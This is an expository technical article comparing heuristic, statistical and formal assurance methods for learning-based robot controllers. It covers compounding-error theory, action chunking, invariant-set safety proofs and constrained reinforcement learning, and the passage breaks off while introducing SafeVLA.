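# Heuristic reliability methods for learning-based robots, compared with formal guarantees

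## Learned robot controllers and three kinds of assurance

A learning-based robot is controlled by a trained neural network instead of hand-written rules. Such robots can fold clothes or assemble objects in arrangements that nobody programmed individually, but they also fail in ways that nobody foresaw. To make failures rarer, engineers penalise dangerous behaviour during training, vary the training conditions, let people correct the robot, let it practise, or monitor the robot for problems with a second program. Most of these methods are heuristic, meaning that engineers expect them to help, and can often measure that they do, but have no proven bound on how often or where the robot will still fail. A smaller group of methods, which grew out of control engineering and the mathematics of program correctness, produces proofs. Every such proof is about a mathematical model of the robot, so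 it depends on assumptions of its own.

### From observation to action

A learning-based robot chooses its actions using a policy, a function that takes in what the robot observes and returns what it does next. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) studied a policy small enough to describe completely. Their robot, a wheeled research platform called the Turtlebot, has to drive to a target without a map and without hitting anything. Each observation is nine numbers: seven distances from a lidar (a laser range-finder) in directions 30° apart, the angle to the target, and the distance to the target. A neural network passes these numbers through two layers of 16 artificial neurons each and outputs one of three actions: move 5 cm forward, turn 30° left, or turn 30° right. The network has fewer than 500 adjustable parameters.

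After the robot moves, the lidar returns new distances and the policy outputs another action. Engineers call this cycle the closed loop, because each action changes the world and so changes the next observation. A rollout is one complete run of the policy, from a starting situation to success, failure or time-out. Because of the loop, a robot's mistakes affect what it observes later, unlike those of a program that labels photographs. After a wrong turn, the robot makes every later observation from the wrong place. A body of theory deals with how such errors accumulate.

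Larger policies often output several actions at once. Agia (2026), in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, describes the usual scheme, in which the policy produces a chunk of actions for the next *h* time steps and the robot executes the first *k* of them before the policy takes in a new observation. During those *k* steps the robot is in effect running open-loop, so if somebody moves the cup it is reaching for, the planned motion stays the same.

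### Where the policy comes from

In reinforcement learning, the policy improves by trial and error, usually in simulation. A formula assigns a reward to each step, and the training algorithm adjusts the network to raise the expected total reward over a rollout. For the wheeled robot, Amir and colleagues set the reward at three times the distance the robot moved closer to the target, minus 0.001 per step to discourage delay, with a bonus of 1 for arriving and a penalty of 1 for a collision. Training weighs this penalty against progress towards the target, but does not forbid collisions. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that standard algorithms optimise task performance and do not guarantee that any safety constraint will be met, either during training or afterwards.

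Imitation learning starts from recordings of people doing the task, often by steering the robot remotely. Training adjusts the network to make the demonstrators' actions as probable as possible, given what the robot observed at the time. The training objective therefore adds up a score for each step of the demonstrations, and does not measure whether the trained policy completes the task when it runs on its own.

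A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a large policy that takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot motions. In *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) represent it as a probability distribution over the next action, given the observations so far and the instruction. Most VLAs have an image encoder, a language model that combines the image with the instruction, and a decoder that turns the result into motor commands. Developers first train the encoder and the language model on images and text from the internet, then fine-tune the whole model on robot demonstrations, mostly by imitation. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, contains about a million demonstrations from 22 kinds of robot. OpenVLA, an openly available model trained on it, has seven billion parameters, compared with the wheeled robot's 500, and this difference in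 size greatly affects what can be proved about each.

### Saying what "correct" means

Proving that a robot behaves well requires a specification, which is a precise statement of which behaviours count as correct. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard approach, in which a behaviour is a sequence of states, possibly infinite, and a specification picks out the acceptable sequences. Temporal logic is a notation for writing such specifications concisely. It adds a few operators about time, chiefly "always" and "eventually", to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not". For the wheeled robot, the specification could be "*always* not in collision, *and eventually* at the target".

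The two halves of that sentence belong to different classes. "Never collides" is a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. "Eventually arrives" is a liveness property, a requirement that something good eventually happens. Lamport (1977), in *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, introduced both terms for computer programs, and Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, later made the definitions exact:

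- With a safety property, every violation happens at an identifiable moment, and nothing after that moment can repair it. Once the robot has hit the table leg, no continuation of the rollout counts as collision-free.
- With a liveness property, no finite stretch of behaviour is ever beyond repair. However long the robot has wandered, some continuation still takes it to the target.

Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property of this kind is the combination of one safety property and one liveness property, so the two types together cover all requirements, at least those on single runs.

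A single rollout can refute a safety property, but no finite test can refute a pure liveness property, because the robot might still arrive after the test ends. Testers can solve this by adding a deadline. "Arrives within two minutes" is strictly a safety property, since it is violated if the robot is still on its way at two minutes, and a timed test can refute it. To prove safety, one looks for an invariant, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. To prove liveness, one needs a quantity that keeps falling and cannot fall forever. Distance to the target may not work, because a robot driving around a sofa has to move away from the target for a while.

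A multistep property is a requirement on a sequence of actions and their consequences. The rule "When an obstacle is straight ahead and the side is free, do not output *forward*" is instead a requirement on a single action. It relates one input of the network to one output, so an analyst can check it without knowing what happens next. Inspecting single actions cannot reveal the fault in a robot that alternates between left and right turns forever, because each turn is harmless on its own and only the sequence is faulty.

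Single-step checks can support conclusions about long runs. If a rule such as "this action never leads from a safe state to an unsafe one" holds for every state the robot can be in, then it holds at every step, which is an invariance argument. But checking such a rule requires a model of what the action does in the world, and a check of the network alone doesn't include one.

### Heuristic, statistical and formal assurance

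The makers of the wheeled robot may want to tell a customer that it will not run into things. The method they used determines what they can honestly claim.

After applying a heuristic method, designers can claim that the robot fails less often in their tests than it did before. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021), in the review *Safe Learning in Robotics*, place such methods at the lowest of three levels of safety, where the designer only encourages the robot to respect a constraint. One common method is to allow violations but penalize them in the training objective. Another is to cap the expected number of violations per run, which does not limit the number in any single run. A robot that averages five unsafe steps per run might take five in every run, or none in 99 runs and 500 in the hundredth.

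A statistical guarantee bounds the probability of failure at a stated confidence. With such a guarantee the makers can claim that the robot fails at most this often, at this confidence, in situations like the ones in the test. In symbols:

P[ s(t) ∈ C for every t from 0 to T ] ≥ 1 − δ, with confidence 1 − α

Here s(t) is the state of the robot and its surroundings at step t, C is the set of safe states, T is the last step of the rollout, and δ is the failure probability the makers will accept. The part before the comma is the requirement that Mestres and colleagues use for safety over a whole run. The statement includes a confidence level because the makers have to infer the true probability from a limited number of rollouts. The number α limits the chance that a lucky batch of tests produced a false bound. P is defined for a particular distribution of starting situations, floors, lighting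 and so on. If the customer's building differs from that distribution (distribution shift), the inequality may still hold, but the guarantee no longer gives any reason to think so.

The words "for every t" need to be inside the brackets so that the probability covers the whole run. Brunke and colleagues instead define their middle level of safety with a separate probability for each constraint at each time step, which is a much weaker guarantee over a long run. If a robot is safe with probability 0.99 at each step, independently of the other steps, its probability of staying safe for 100 steps is only about 0.37.

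A formal guarantee is a proof that the specification holds in every case that a stated mathematical model covers. The makers can then claim that the robot never fails in any such case:

s(t) ∈ C for every t ≥ 0, every s(0) ∈ S₀ and every w(t) ∈ W, where s(t+1) = f( s(t), π(s(t)), w(t) )

S₀ is the set of permitted starting states, and π is the policy. The disturbance at step t, such as a slippery patch or a sensor error, is w(t), and W is the set of disturbances that the model allows for. The model of motion, f, returns the next state from the present state, the action and the disturbance. The statement contains no probabilities, and a single bad case among billions makes it false.

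The formula is strong, but it depends on f, W and S₀, which people choose. Brunke and colleagues write that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in how the problem is formulated. Throughout their review, they assume that the robot has direct, if noisy, measurements of its state, and they leave aside how it would obtain them. The formula above does the same, since π(s(t)) assumes that the policy has access to the state of the world. This simplification is tolerable for a robot with wheel encoders and a lidar in a static arena. But a VLA receives camera images, and a model that covers it would have to describe how every kitchen looks from every angle.

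A formal guarantee is also only as useful as the property it proves. A robot that never moves provably satisfies the safety property "never drives into an obstacle", so customers would want a liveness property as well. In either formula, this means replacing "stays in C" with "is at the target at some step", which is usually harder to prove.

Manganaris and colleagues distinguish falsification, the deliberate search for a counterexample, from verification, which establishes that none exists. A long, well-designed search that finds no failures is encouraging, but it is heuristic evidence unless the search is exhaustive or a statistical argument supports it.

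### The claim of 2022

Amir and colleagues describe the existing methods for making learning-based robots more reliable as "mostly heuristic in nature". They write that the more formal approaches cover only a system's input-output relations and leave out the repeated invocations of the network and its interaction with the environment. They conclude that existing methods cannot offer "rigorous guarantees regarding the correctness of multistep robotic systems", and so are insufficient for detecting various safety and liveness violations.

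The passage is a paragraph with a dozen references, and it deserves a careful reading because the paper's own contribution is meant to fill the gap it describes. That contribution is checking navigation policies with verification software, over several consecutive steps where the property requires it. A few exceptions would not refute "mostly heuristic", which describes the bulk of a literature, but a single sound counterexample would refute the much stronger conclusion about guarantees. There were possible counterexamples at the time. Brunke and colleagues had already given one of the three main parts of their review to methods that certify learned controllers when the robot's dynamics are uncertain, and Amir and colleagues themselves mention growing attention to verifying systems that invoke a network many times. Whether the conclusion holds may also depend on whether "rigorous" includes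 a bound on failure probability at a stated confidence or only proofs that cover every case.

In 2022 the question mostly concerned research robots in arenas. Li and colleagues now describe VLAs as deployed in industrial manufacturing, service delivery and agriculture, with healthcare uses under exploration, and Manganaris and colleagues include household assistants among the roles becoming viable. A conventional assembly-line robot repeats one motion in surroundings engineers arranged for it, so its behaviour over many steps is much the same every day, whereas a robot in a home faces a new sequence of steps nearly every time. Agia judges that today's VLAs fall well short of human reliability and are sensitive to lighting, the shape and position of objects, and even the phrasing of an instruction. He adds that behaviours that work reliably on their own often fail when chained together, because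 an early step can make a later one infeasible. A robot's motion, unlike text on a screen, may also be impossible to undo.

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether the claim was right and whether it still is:

- theory about how errors grow over the length of a rollout;
- controlled experiments, which compare a policy trained or monitored in one way with a policy trained or monitored in another;
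- repeated trials and stress tests, from which statisticians can derive bounds on failure rates;
- exhaustive verification, in which software checks every input or every trajectory that a model allows;
- safety filters, programs that check each proposed action and replace it if it would leave a set of safe states, together with the proofs behind them;
- the records of deployed fleets, accident investigations and certification, where the model, the test distribution and the specification all meet conditions that their authors did not choose.

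## The theory of errors that accumulate over many steps

If steps are independent and one wrong step ruins the run, making a robot 99.9% reliable per step instead of 99% only postpones the problem described in the previous section. At 99.9%, its chance of completing 1,000 steps is again about 37%. To complete them 99% of the time, it would have to make no more than about one wrong step in 100,000. A policy that outputs ten actions a second gets through 1,000 steps in under two minutes, so by this calculation even a short household task needs a tiny error rate per step.

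The calculation is a poor model of a closed loop. A small error can put the robot in a situation that was not in its training data, where another error is much more likely than one in a thousand. But the robot also observes the effect of its error and may correct it before the task fails.

A toy model illustrates how much depends on which effect is stronger. Let e(t) be the robot's distance from its intended path at step t. Each step multiplies the old error by a factor g and adds 1 mm of new error:

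e(t+1) = g · e(t) + 1 mm

Each step adds 1 mm of new error in all three of the following cases. If feedback halves the old error at each step (g = 0.5), the robot never strays more than 2 mm, however long the run. If the old error persists (g = 1), the robot is 10 cm off after 100 steps. If the old error grows by 5% per step (g = 1.05), the robot is 2.6 m off after 100 steps. Because the new error per step is the same, a test of single-step accuracy would give the same result in all three cases.

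### Why an imitator's cost can grow with the square of the run

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) analyzes how errors accumulate when a policy copies an expert over a run of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. Let ε be the probability that the learner chooses a different action from the expert, averaged over the situations that *the expert* meets. Developers measure roughly this when they test a policy on held-out demonstrations.

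The argument goes as follows. Until its first mistake, the learner has done exactly what the expert would have done, so it is still in the kind of situation where ε applies. Over T steps, the probability that it makes a first mistake is therefore at most Tε. After that mistake there is no information about how it behaves, so the proof assumes the worst, which is that every remaining step costs 1. The mistake then adds at most T to the total. Multiplying the two gives

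J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + T²ε

where J is the expected total cost of a run. Doubling the length of the task quadruples the possible extra cost, because a longer run has more opportunities for a first mistake and also more steps left to spoil.

No general argument can improve on this rate, because some problems reach it. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training it receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last prediction. An error rate of 0.001 in training would suggest 0.1 mistakes in 100 items, but the formula for the example gives about 4.7, and about 17.7 for 200 items.

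### Collecting labels where the learner goes

The weak point in the first argument is its assumption that nothing is known after the first mistake. Ross and colleagues remove this assumption with an algorithm called DAgger (dataset aggregation). The developer first trains a policy on ordinary demonstrations, then runs it and records the situations it gets into. The expert labels each situation with the action they would have taken. The developer adds these labels to the dataset, trains a new policy on all the data collected so far, and repeats. The data then include situations that follow the learner's own mistakes, along with the expert's actions for recovering from them.

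For the analysis, ε is now the error rate in situations that *the learner* meets. A second number, u, is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The theorem says that

J(learner) ≤ J(expert) + uTε

The proof uses runs in which the learner controls the first t steps and the expert controls the rest. Giving the learner one more step raises the expected cost by at most u times the probability that the two disagree at that step. Extending the learner's control from no steps to all T therefore raises the expected cost by at most uTε.

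With DAgger, the extra cost now grows in proportion to T as long as u stays small, which requires that the expert can recover from the robot's mistakes. If the robot has drifted towards a sofa and the expert can steer it back within a few steps, u is a small constant. If the robot has dropped a glass, even the expert can't repair the situation, so u may be as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic again.

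The algorithm's guarantee also requires a number of training rounds roughly proportional to uT, and it ensures only that at least one of the resulting policies is good, so the developer still has to find out which. The basic version assumes unlimited data in each round and a training loss that is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). A neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in the network's adjustable parameters. The term ε now stands for the error of the best single policy on all the situations collected, which may be larger than the error on clean demonstrations because the policy has more to learn. The experiments with human correction covered in a later section violate most of these conditions.

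### Continuous actions

In both bounds, a mistake is any action that differs from the expert's. This makes sense for a policy that chooses between *forward*, *left* and *right*. But a robot arm's commands are real numbers, and by this definition a learner that outputs 0.3714 where the expert output 0.3715 has made a mistake.

In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) consider simple functions on an interval, learned from n exact examples. The typical error shrinks to about 1/n, but the probability that the learned action differs from the expert's stays at 1, so ε = 1 and the bound T²ε is vacuous. Rounding actions to a grid makes exact matches possible, but the rounding errors can themselves compound.

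Their own theorems measure how far the learner's action is from the expert's, and the worst case turns out to be exponential. The main result applies under conditions that look harmless:

- The robot's motion is smooth and deterministic, and the effect of any disturbance dies away exponentially, both with the expert in control and with no control at all.
- The learner has n demonstrations. It does not know the equations of motion, and it cannot practise or ask the expert for more.
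- The learned policy is "simple". It uses only the current state, its average action varies smoothly with that state, and any randomness it adds is the same in every state.

Under these conditions, there is a family of problems in which learners can reduce the error on the expert's states to a small value εₙ. But for every algorithm that returns a simple policy, there is at least one problem in the family where running the policy for T steps adds a cost of at least a constant times 1.05^T · εₙ, up to a cap. Since 1.05^100 is about 130, an error that looks negligible on demonstrations can be large after a few hundred steps.

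The proof uses two robots whose demonstrations look identical. Each robot's expert keeps it on course but would drive the other robot off course, and the learner cannot tell which robot it has. The paper illustrates the same problem with a one-dimensional system, though this one, unlike the robots in the theorem, is unstable even when left alone. Let the deviation follow x(t+1) = ±1.1 · x(t) + u(t), where u(t) is now the action and the learner does not know the sign (1.1 is chosen for convenience). Near zero, any smooth deterministic policy is approximately u = kx plus a constant, so each step multiplies differences in x by 1.1 + k or by −1.1 + k, depending on the sign. No choice of k makes both factors smaller than 1 in size. For example, k = −1.1 makes the first factor zero but the second −2.2.

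Simchowitz and colleagues also simulated the hard case from their proof. During training, the policy's error on held-out demonstrations fell, but the policy performed worse in use. Random actions did better than every learned policy because this system settles down unless it is steered wrongly.

If the robot may be unstable without control, the factor worsens to 2^T. No algorithm that learns only from expert demonstrations can avoid this, even if its policies are random, abrupt or have memory. The number of state dimensions this theorem requires grows with the logarithm of T. Another theorem in the same paper shows that plain imitation avoids exponential growth if the demonstrations are spread widely enough around the expert's usual path and the expert corrects disturbances.

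### Predicting several actions at once

The action chunks described in the previous section are one way to limit this accumulation, even though the robot cannot correct errors while it executes a chunk open-loop. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) explains this through stability. The paper assumes that the robot is stable without feedback, meaning that if two runs differ in their starting state or in one action, the effect of this difference shrinks at least as fast as C·ρ^t, where C is a constant and ρ is less than 1. A badly learned policy can destroy this stability by reacting wrongly to every small deviation. If the robot instead executes a long enough chunk, the deviation fades before the policy reacts again.

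Their theorem requires the chunk to consist of the actions a stabilising controller would take in some model of the robot, although the model need not be accurate. The required chunk length grows only with the logarithm of C and of a limit on how sharply the policy reacts, but it increases as ρ approaches 1. The error over the whole run is then at most a constant multiple of the error on the demonstrations, and the constant does not depend on T. The robot must execute the chunk, so predicting 20 actions and using only the first does not meet the theorem's conditions.

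Zhang and colleagues caution that chunking relies on the robot being stable by itself. Robot arms often come close to this, because the policy only outputs target positions for the hand and a fast low-level controller tracks them. For unstable robots, they propose adding random noise to the expert's motion during some demonstrations while recording the actions the expert intended, so that the data include examples of the expert recovering. They prove that for smooth systems, one round of such data can prevent errors from growing exponentially, without the further queries to the expert that DAgger requires.

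Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, do without the stability assumption. They assume only that a difference of size δ in the state or in the action changes the next state by at most δ, and that a difference of δ in the state changes the policy's action by at most δ. A single-step policy that is off by δ can then be off by 2δ one step later, once through the state and once through the action, and 2^T follows. With chunks of k actions, the policy reacts to the deviation only once per chunk. Each of the k actions can add another δ, so the deviation grows to (k+1)δ by the end of the chunk, and the whole run gives

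(k+1)^(T/k) instead of 2^T

For 100 steps in chunks of 10, this is about 26 billion instead of 10^30, which is much smaller but still useless as a guarantee for any particular robot.

Lazzati and colleagues prove the same bound for a policy that outputs one action per step but bases it on an observation from k steps earlier. In this setting, using an older observation limits the accumulation of errors because less error had accumulated when it was made, and making fewer decisions gives no further protection. The bound holds only if the policy can accurately predict the expert's later actions from the older observation.

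Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested whether twelve simulated manipulation tasks have the stability that Zhang and colleagues assume. At each of many states, Goyal added a small error to one action, replayed the following actions unchanged, and measured whether the difference between the runs with and without the error grew or shrank. In any set of runs, at most 5.5% of states led to a difference that clearly shrank over 24 steps, while between 3% and 31% led to one that clearly grew. For most of the remaining states, the difference changed by less than a factor of two in either direction, which corresponds to a g close to 1 in the toy model.

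Letting the policy observe and replan at every step rarely produced clear shrinkage either. Differences clearly grew in 40% to 85% of states over the first 8 steps and then tended to level off, which doesn't look like steady exponential growth. These results cast doubt on how often the chunking theorem's assumption holds with useful constants, but they don't refute the theorem, which allows for initial growth and slow decay. The experiment injected one error at a time, so it does not show how errors from successive steps combine.

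### Dead ends and invariant sets

The results so far concern errors that the robot might still correct, but a situation can become impossible to correct before anything has visibly gone wrong. A robot that drives straight ahead at 1 m/s and can brake at 0.5 m/s² needs v²/(2a) = 1²/(2 × 0.5) = 1 m to stop. If an obstacle stands 0.9 m ahead and the robot cannot steer around it, a collision is already unavoidable. If a program checks before each move whether the next 0.1 m is free, the check will still pass at this point.

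The check passes, although a collision is already certain. If the robot brakes immediately, it will hit the obstacle at about 0.3 m/s. If it keeps going until the check first rejects a move, less than 0.1 m will remain, and it will hit the obstacle at about 0.95 m/s. The check was correct that each approved move was free of obstacles, but checking one move at a time did not prevent the collision.

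A dead end is a state in which the robot has not yet failed but can no longer finish safely. The state here consists of the distance d to the obstacle and the speed v. With these brakes the stopping distance in metres is v², so the dead ends are the states in which d is positive but less than v². Dead ends don't have to involve speed. A robot that has sealed a box before putting the last item in may also be in one, if it can't reopen the box.

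Let S be the set of states with d ≥ v², where d is the distance to the obstacle in metres and v is the robot's speed in m/s. To avoid dead ends, the program checks whether an action would leave the robot in S at the end of the step. If so, it allows the action; otherwise, it brakes. At 1 m/s with steps of 0.1 s, the robot may then continue at full speed only if the obstacle is at least 1.1 m away.

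S is an invariant set under this rule, meaning that the robot never leaves it once inside. The only action that needs proof is braking, because the rule checks every other action. If the robot brakes for a time τ without coming to a stop, then

- its new speed is v − 0.5τ, whose square is v² − vτ + 0.25τ²;
- it has travelled vτ − 0.25τ², so the new distance is d − vτ + 0.25τ².

Subtracting the first from the second leaves d − v², the same margin the robot had before. A robot that starts in S therefore stays in S if it brakes. If the robot stops during the step, it stops with d − v² metres to spare and stays there.

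The rest of the proof is by induction. The robot starts in S. If it is in S at some step, it is in S at the next one, because the rule chooses either an approved action or braking. So it is in S at every step. No state in S lies beyond the obstacle, and because the robot only moves forwards, it cannot pass the obstacle during a step and end that step in front of it. The robot therefore never collides, however long the run is.

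An invariant set lets a single-step argument avoid the accumulation of risk calculated at the start of the section. At 99.9% reliability, each step adds a small chance of failure, but a robot kept inside an invariant set has none if the model is right. If the floor is wet and the robot can brake at only 0.4 m/s², it needs 1.25 m to stop from 1 m/s, and it can no longer avoid failure from some states that were proved safe. The designer can allow for this by calculating S with the weakest braking the robot might ever have, but this makes the robot slower or more cautious.

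Short algebra like this is rarely enough for robots with more complicated motion. One alternative is reachability analysis, which Manganaris and colleagues describe as determining whether a system can ever get from one state to a given undesirable or target state. Safety filters, covered in a later section, apply the same kind of rule to a neural network's output.

### Worst cases and failure rates

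The bounds on imitation describe the worst case and do not predict how often a given robot fails. An upper bound can be too weak to exclude any outcome. For example, with T = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, Ross and Bagnell's T²ε is 1,000, the highest possible cost of a 1,000-step run. The lower bounds establish that a bad problem exists, but not that a particular task, such as folding towels, is one.

Lazzati and colleagues' own experiments show that practical results can differ greatly from what the theorem's bounds suggest. They trained policies on Libero-90, a set of 90 simulated manipulation tasks with human demonstrations. Single-step policies, for which the worst case is 2^T, succeeded in 68.9% of runs. Policies that executed chunks succeeded in 89.2%, and policies that acted on older observations in 94.0%. On a tool-hanging task from a different benchmark, the success rates were 28.0%, 75.2%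 and 51.6%, respectively. The theorem gives chunked and delayed policies the same bound, yet their success rates on this task differ by more than 20 percentage points.

Some of the difference between policies has little to do with accumulating error. In one Libero task, the demonstrators paused for several steps when they reached a drawer handle, perhaps to make sure of their grip. A policy whose only input is the current image has no record of how long the robot has paused, so it may move too early, while a chunk of actions predicted together can include the whole pause.

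*To Distill or Decide?* (2025), which compares imitation with reinforcement learning for policies that see only part of the situation, includes its own theorem, in which error may compound with the length of the run. The paper describes this result as "only an upper bound", and only for a stylised setting. DAgger performed best in all of the paper's tasks, as the theory gave reason to hope, but the size of its advantage had to be measured by experiment.

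The invariance proof is much stronger because it rules out collisions in every run that its model covers. But it does not estimate how often a warehouse robot starts outside the invariant set or drives onto a wet floor.

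## Experiments with penalties and constraints during training

The braking rule in the previous section works because someone calculated the safe states from a model of the brakes. For most learned robots, nobody can do this calculation, but developers usually have a simulator, where crashes do no damage. They can let the robot crash there thousands of times, penalize crashes in the training objective, and expect the finished policy to crash less often.

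### Putting a price on collisions

The simplest change is a reward penalty, a fixed amount that the training algorithm subtracts whenever something unsafe happens. Amir and colleagues subtract 1 for each collision of their wheeled robot. Suppose this robot is half a metre from its target and can either squeeze through a narrow gap or take a detour of 40 extra steps.

- The detour costs 40 × 0.001 = 0.04 in reward. It does not affect the total reward for progress, which depends only on how much closer to the target the robot ends up.
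- A collision in the gap costs 1 for the penalty, 1 for the missed arrival bonus and 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the missed progress, or 3.5 in total.

The gap therefore has the higher expected reward whenever the collision probability there is below 0.04/3.5, or about 1.1%. A perfectly trained policy would take that risk every time. Raising the penalty to 10 lowers the threshold to about 0.3%, but no finite penalty brings it to zero.

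Very large penalties can make training unstable, as Mestres and colleagues found when they increased the safety penalties for a small drone learning to fly around obstacles. Penalties worked better on a humanoid robot's squatting task, where a well-chosen penalty weight gave about the same safety and performance as the team's own, more elaborate method. But the right weight depended heavily on the task, and the team knew of no way to choose it in advance. In practice, developers have to train the robot several times with different weights and compare the results.

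### A budget for expected cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, developers instead choose how much unsafe behaviour they will accept, and the algorithm has to find the best policy within that limit:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

J_R(π) is the expected total reward of a run under policy π, J_C(π) is the expected total cost, and d is the cost budget. A step has a cost of 1 if the robot collides and 0 otherwise. A budget is easier to discuss with a customer than a penalty, since "at most one collision per hundred runs" has an obvious meaning.

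With d = 0.01, the constraint allows ten collisions in 1,000 runs, and all ten may come from one kind of situation. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 runs involve a glass door, and the robot hits the door in half of them. The policy satisfies the constraint, but in a building where a fifth of the runs involve glass doors, the robot would collide in 10% of runs.

A budget on the expected number of collisions per run limits the fraction of runs that contain any. If the expected number is at most 0.01, then at most 1% of runs can contain a collision, because each such run has at least one. This limit is only useful for budgets below 1, since a budget of 1 or more allows a collision in every run.

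Many algorithms also discount the cost, multiplying the cost at step t by γ^t, where γ is slightly less than 1. Discounting makes the mathematics of long runs easier but weakens the constraint. With γ = 0.99, a collision at step 460 counts as only 0.0098. A policy that collides once in every run, but never before step 460, would therefore meet the budget of 0.01. For a robot that takes ten actions a second, step 460 is 46 seconds into the run.

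### The Lagrangian method

The usual way to solve the constrained problem is to turn the budget back into a penalty and let the algorithm adjust its size. The Lagrangian method maximises

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ · (J_C(π) − d)

over policies, where λ ≥ 0, the multiplier, is the current price of a collision. After each round of training the algorithm changes the price:

λ ← max( 0, λ + η · (J_C(π) − d) )

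The penalty weight λ rises when the robot collides more often than the budget allows and falls when it collides less often. The learning rate η determines how fast λ changes.

Suppose the robot averages 0.05 collisions per run, the limit is 0.01 and the step size η is 10. The penalty λ then rises by 0.4 per round. If λ starts at 0 and the robot only begins to avoid collisions once λ reaches 4, it exceeds the limit for ten rounds. After that it may stop colliding altogether, but λ then falls by only 0.1 per round, so the robot may be overcautious for a long time. Eventually the penalty is low enough for collisions to be worthwhile again, and the cycle repeats.

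In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use control theory to explain these oscillations. The multiplier is a running sum of past violations, so it always reacts late. They trained policies for two simulated driving tasks with four learning algorithms. With the classical update, the policies exceeded their cost limit during 55% to 81% of training, depending on the task and algorithm. Their own update, which estimates disturbances and compensates for them, reduced this to between 29% and 71%. Violations during training matter mainly to developers who train on a physical robot, since those in a simulator harm nobody. In a simulated swimming task, they also measured the final policies and found violation rates of 12% and 14% even with the improved update.

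In *PPO-EAL*, Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested constrained training on more realistic robots. Their method extends the Lagrangian objective with a quadratic penalty for exceeding the budget and a term that damps the oscillations of λ. In one task, a simulated four-legged robot, ANYmal-C, had to walk. Its joints were allowed to leave a set range of positions in at most 1% of samples, exceed a speed limit in at most 0.1%, and exceed a torque limit in at most 0.005%.

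The researchers repeated the training with five random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices made in training. Averaged over the seeds, the damped version met all three limits, which the paper marks as a success. But two of the five policies clearly exceeded at least one limit, and a third exceeded one slightly. A customer receives a single policy, so the developer would still have to test the one that goes into the robot.

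Ding and colleagues also used their method to train a robot arm to fit a gear onto a shaft. In simulation, the constraint allowed contact forces to exceed 15 N in at most 0.2% of samples. They then transferred the policy to a physical arm without further training. Over 20 trials, it succeeded 80% of the time, compared with 30% for a policy trained without constraints by proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In successful trials, the mean peak force fell from 53.4 N to 28.7 N, or to 21.5 N with the damped version.

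This is a large improvement, even though the typical peak was still well above 15 N. The training constraint does not rule out such peaks. In a run of 1,000 steps, 0.2% is two steps, so every run could include a short spike. The constraint also counts a sample at 60 N the same as one at 16 N. The force figures exclude failed trials. Ding and colleagues describe the constraints as "soft" and plan to add a program that checks actions during operation.

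### Limiting the change in each update

Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) tried to keep the policy within its cost limit throughout training. Their method, Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), predicts the cost of a new policy before adopting it. This is difficult because the algorithm only has data from the old policy, and the new one will meet different situations. Imitation learning has the same problem when the learner strays from the expert's path.

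CPO evaluates the new policy's actions in the old policy's situations, and limits how much the two policies may differ. The measure of difference is the average KL divergence, which is zero when two policies choose every action with the same probabilities. If r is the largest divergence allowed per update, then

J_C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2r) · γ · A / (1 − γ)²

where A is the most that the new policy's choice of action changes the expected future cost in any single state, compared with following the old policy.

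The bound assumes that some permitted update satisfies the constraint as predicted from the old policy's data, that the algorithm solves each update problem exactly, and that it uses the true expected costs. Practical versions of CPO approximate the update and estimate the costs from a limited number of runs, so the bound doesn't strictly apply to them.

Even when the bound applies, it can be very weak. With r = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the second term is about 1,400 × A. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted total can never exceed 100, so the bound rules out no possible cost once A is above about 0.07. The formula is still useful for showing that smaller updates are safer. But it bounds only the expected cost of the next policy, so a policy that satisfied it could still hit half the glass doors it encounters.

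### Rules written by experts

A training signal that marks collisions contains no information about how to avoid them. Corsi, Yerushalmi and colleagues (2022), a group that overlaps with Amir and colleagues, let experts add this knowledge in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Robotics via Scenario-Based Programming*. In scenario-based programming, an expert writes each rule as a separate program that follows what the robot does and can mark next actions as forbidden. One rule for the wheeled robot forbids turning back and forth on the spot. After a left turn, the program marks a right turn as forbidden until the robot has done something else.

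During training, the policy can still choose a forbidden action, but each such choice adds to a cost that the Lagrangian method keeps low. Corsi and colleagues report that the rules made the robot safer and better at reaching its target, in simulation and on the physical platform.

These rules can describe multistep behaviour because each program keeps track of what happened earlier. But each rule covers only the pattern it was written for. A robot that drives in a circle forever never breaks the back-and-forth rule, so the expert would have to anticipate circling and write another rule for it. Because the rules enter training as costs, the finished policy may still break them occasionally.

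### A constrained vision-language-action model

Constrained training also works with much larger policies. In *SafeVLA* (2025), Borong Zhang and colleagues took a policy that could already follow instructions in simulated homes and trained it further with a Lagrangian method. The tasks were finding an object, picking one up and fetching one from elsewhere in the home. The researchers assigned costs to unsafe events, such as disturbing fragile objects, and measured both task success and accumulated cost.

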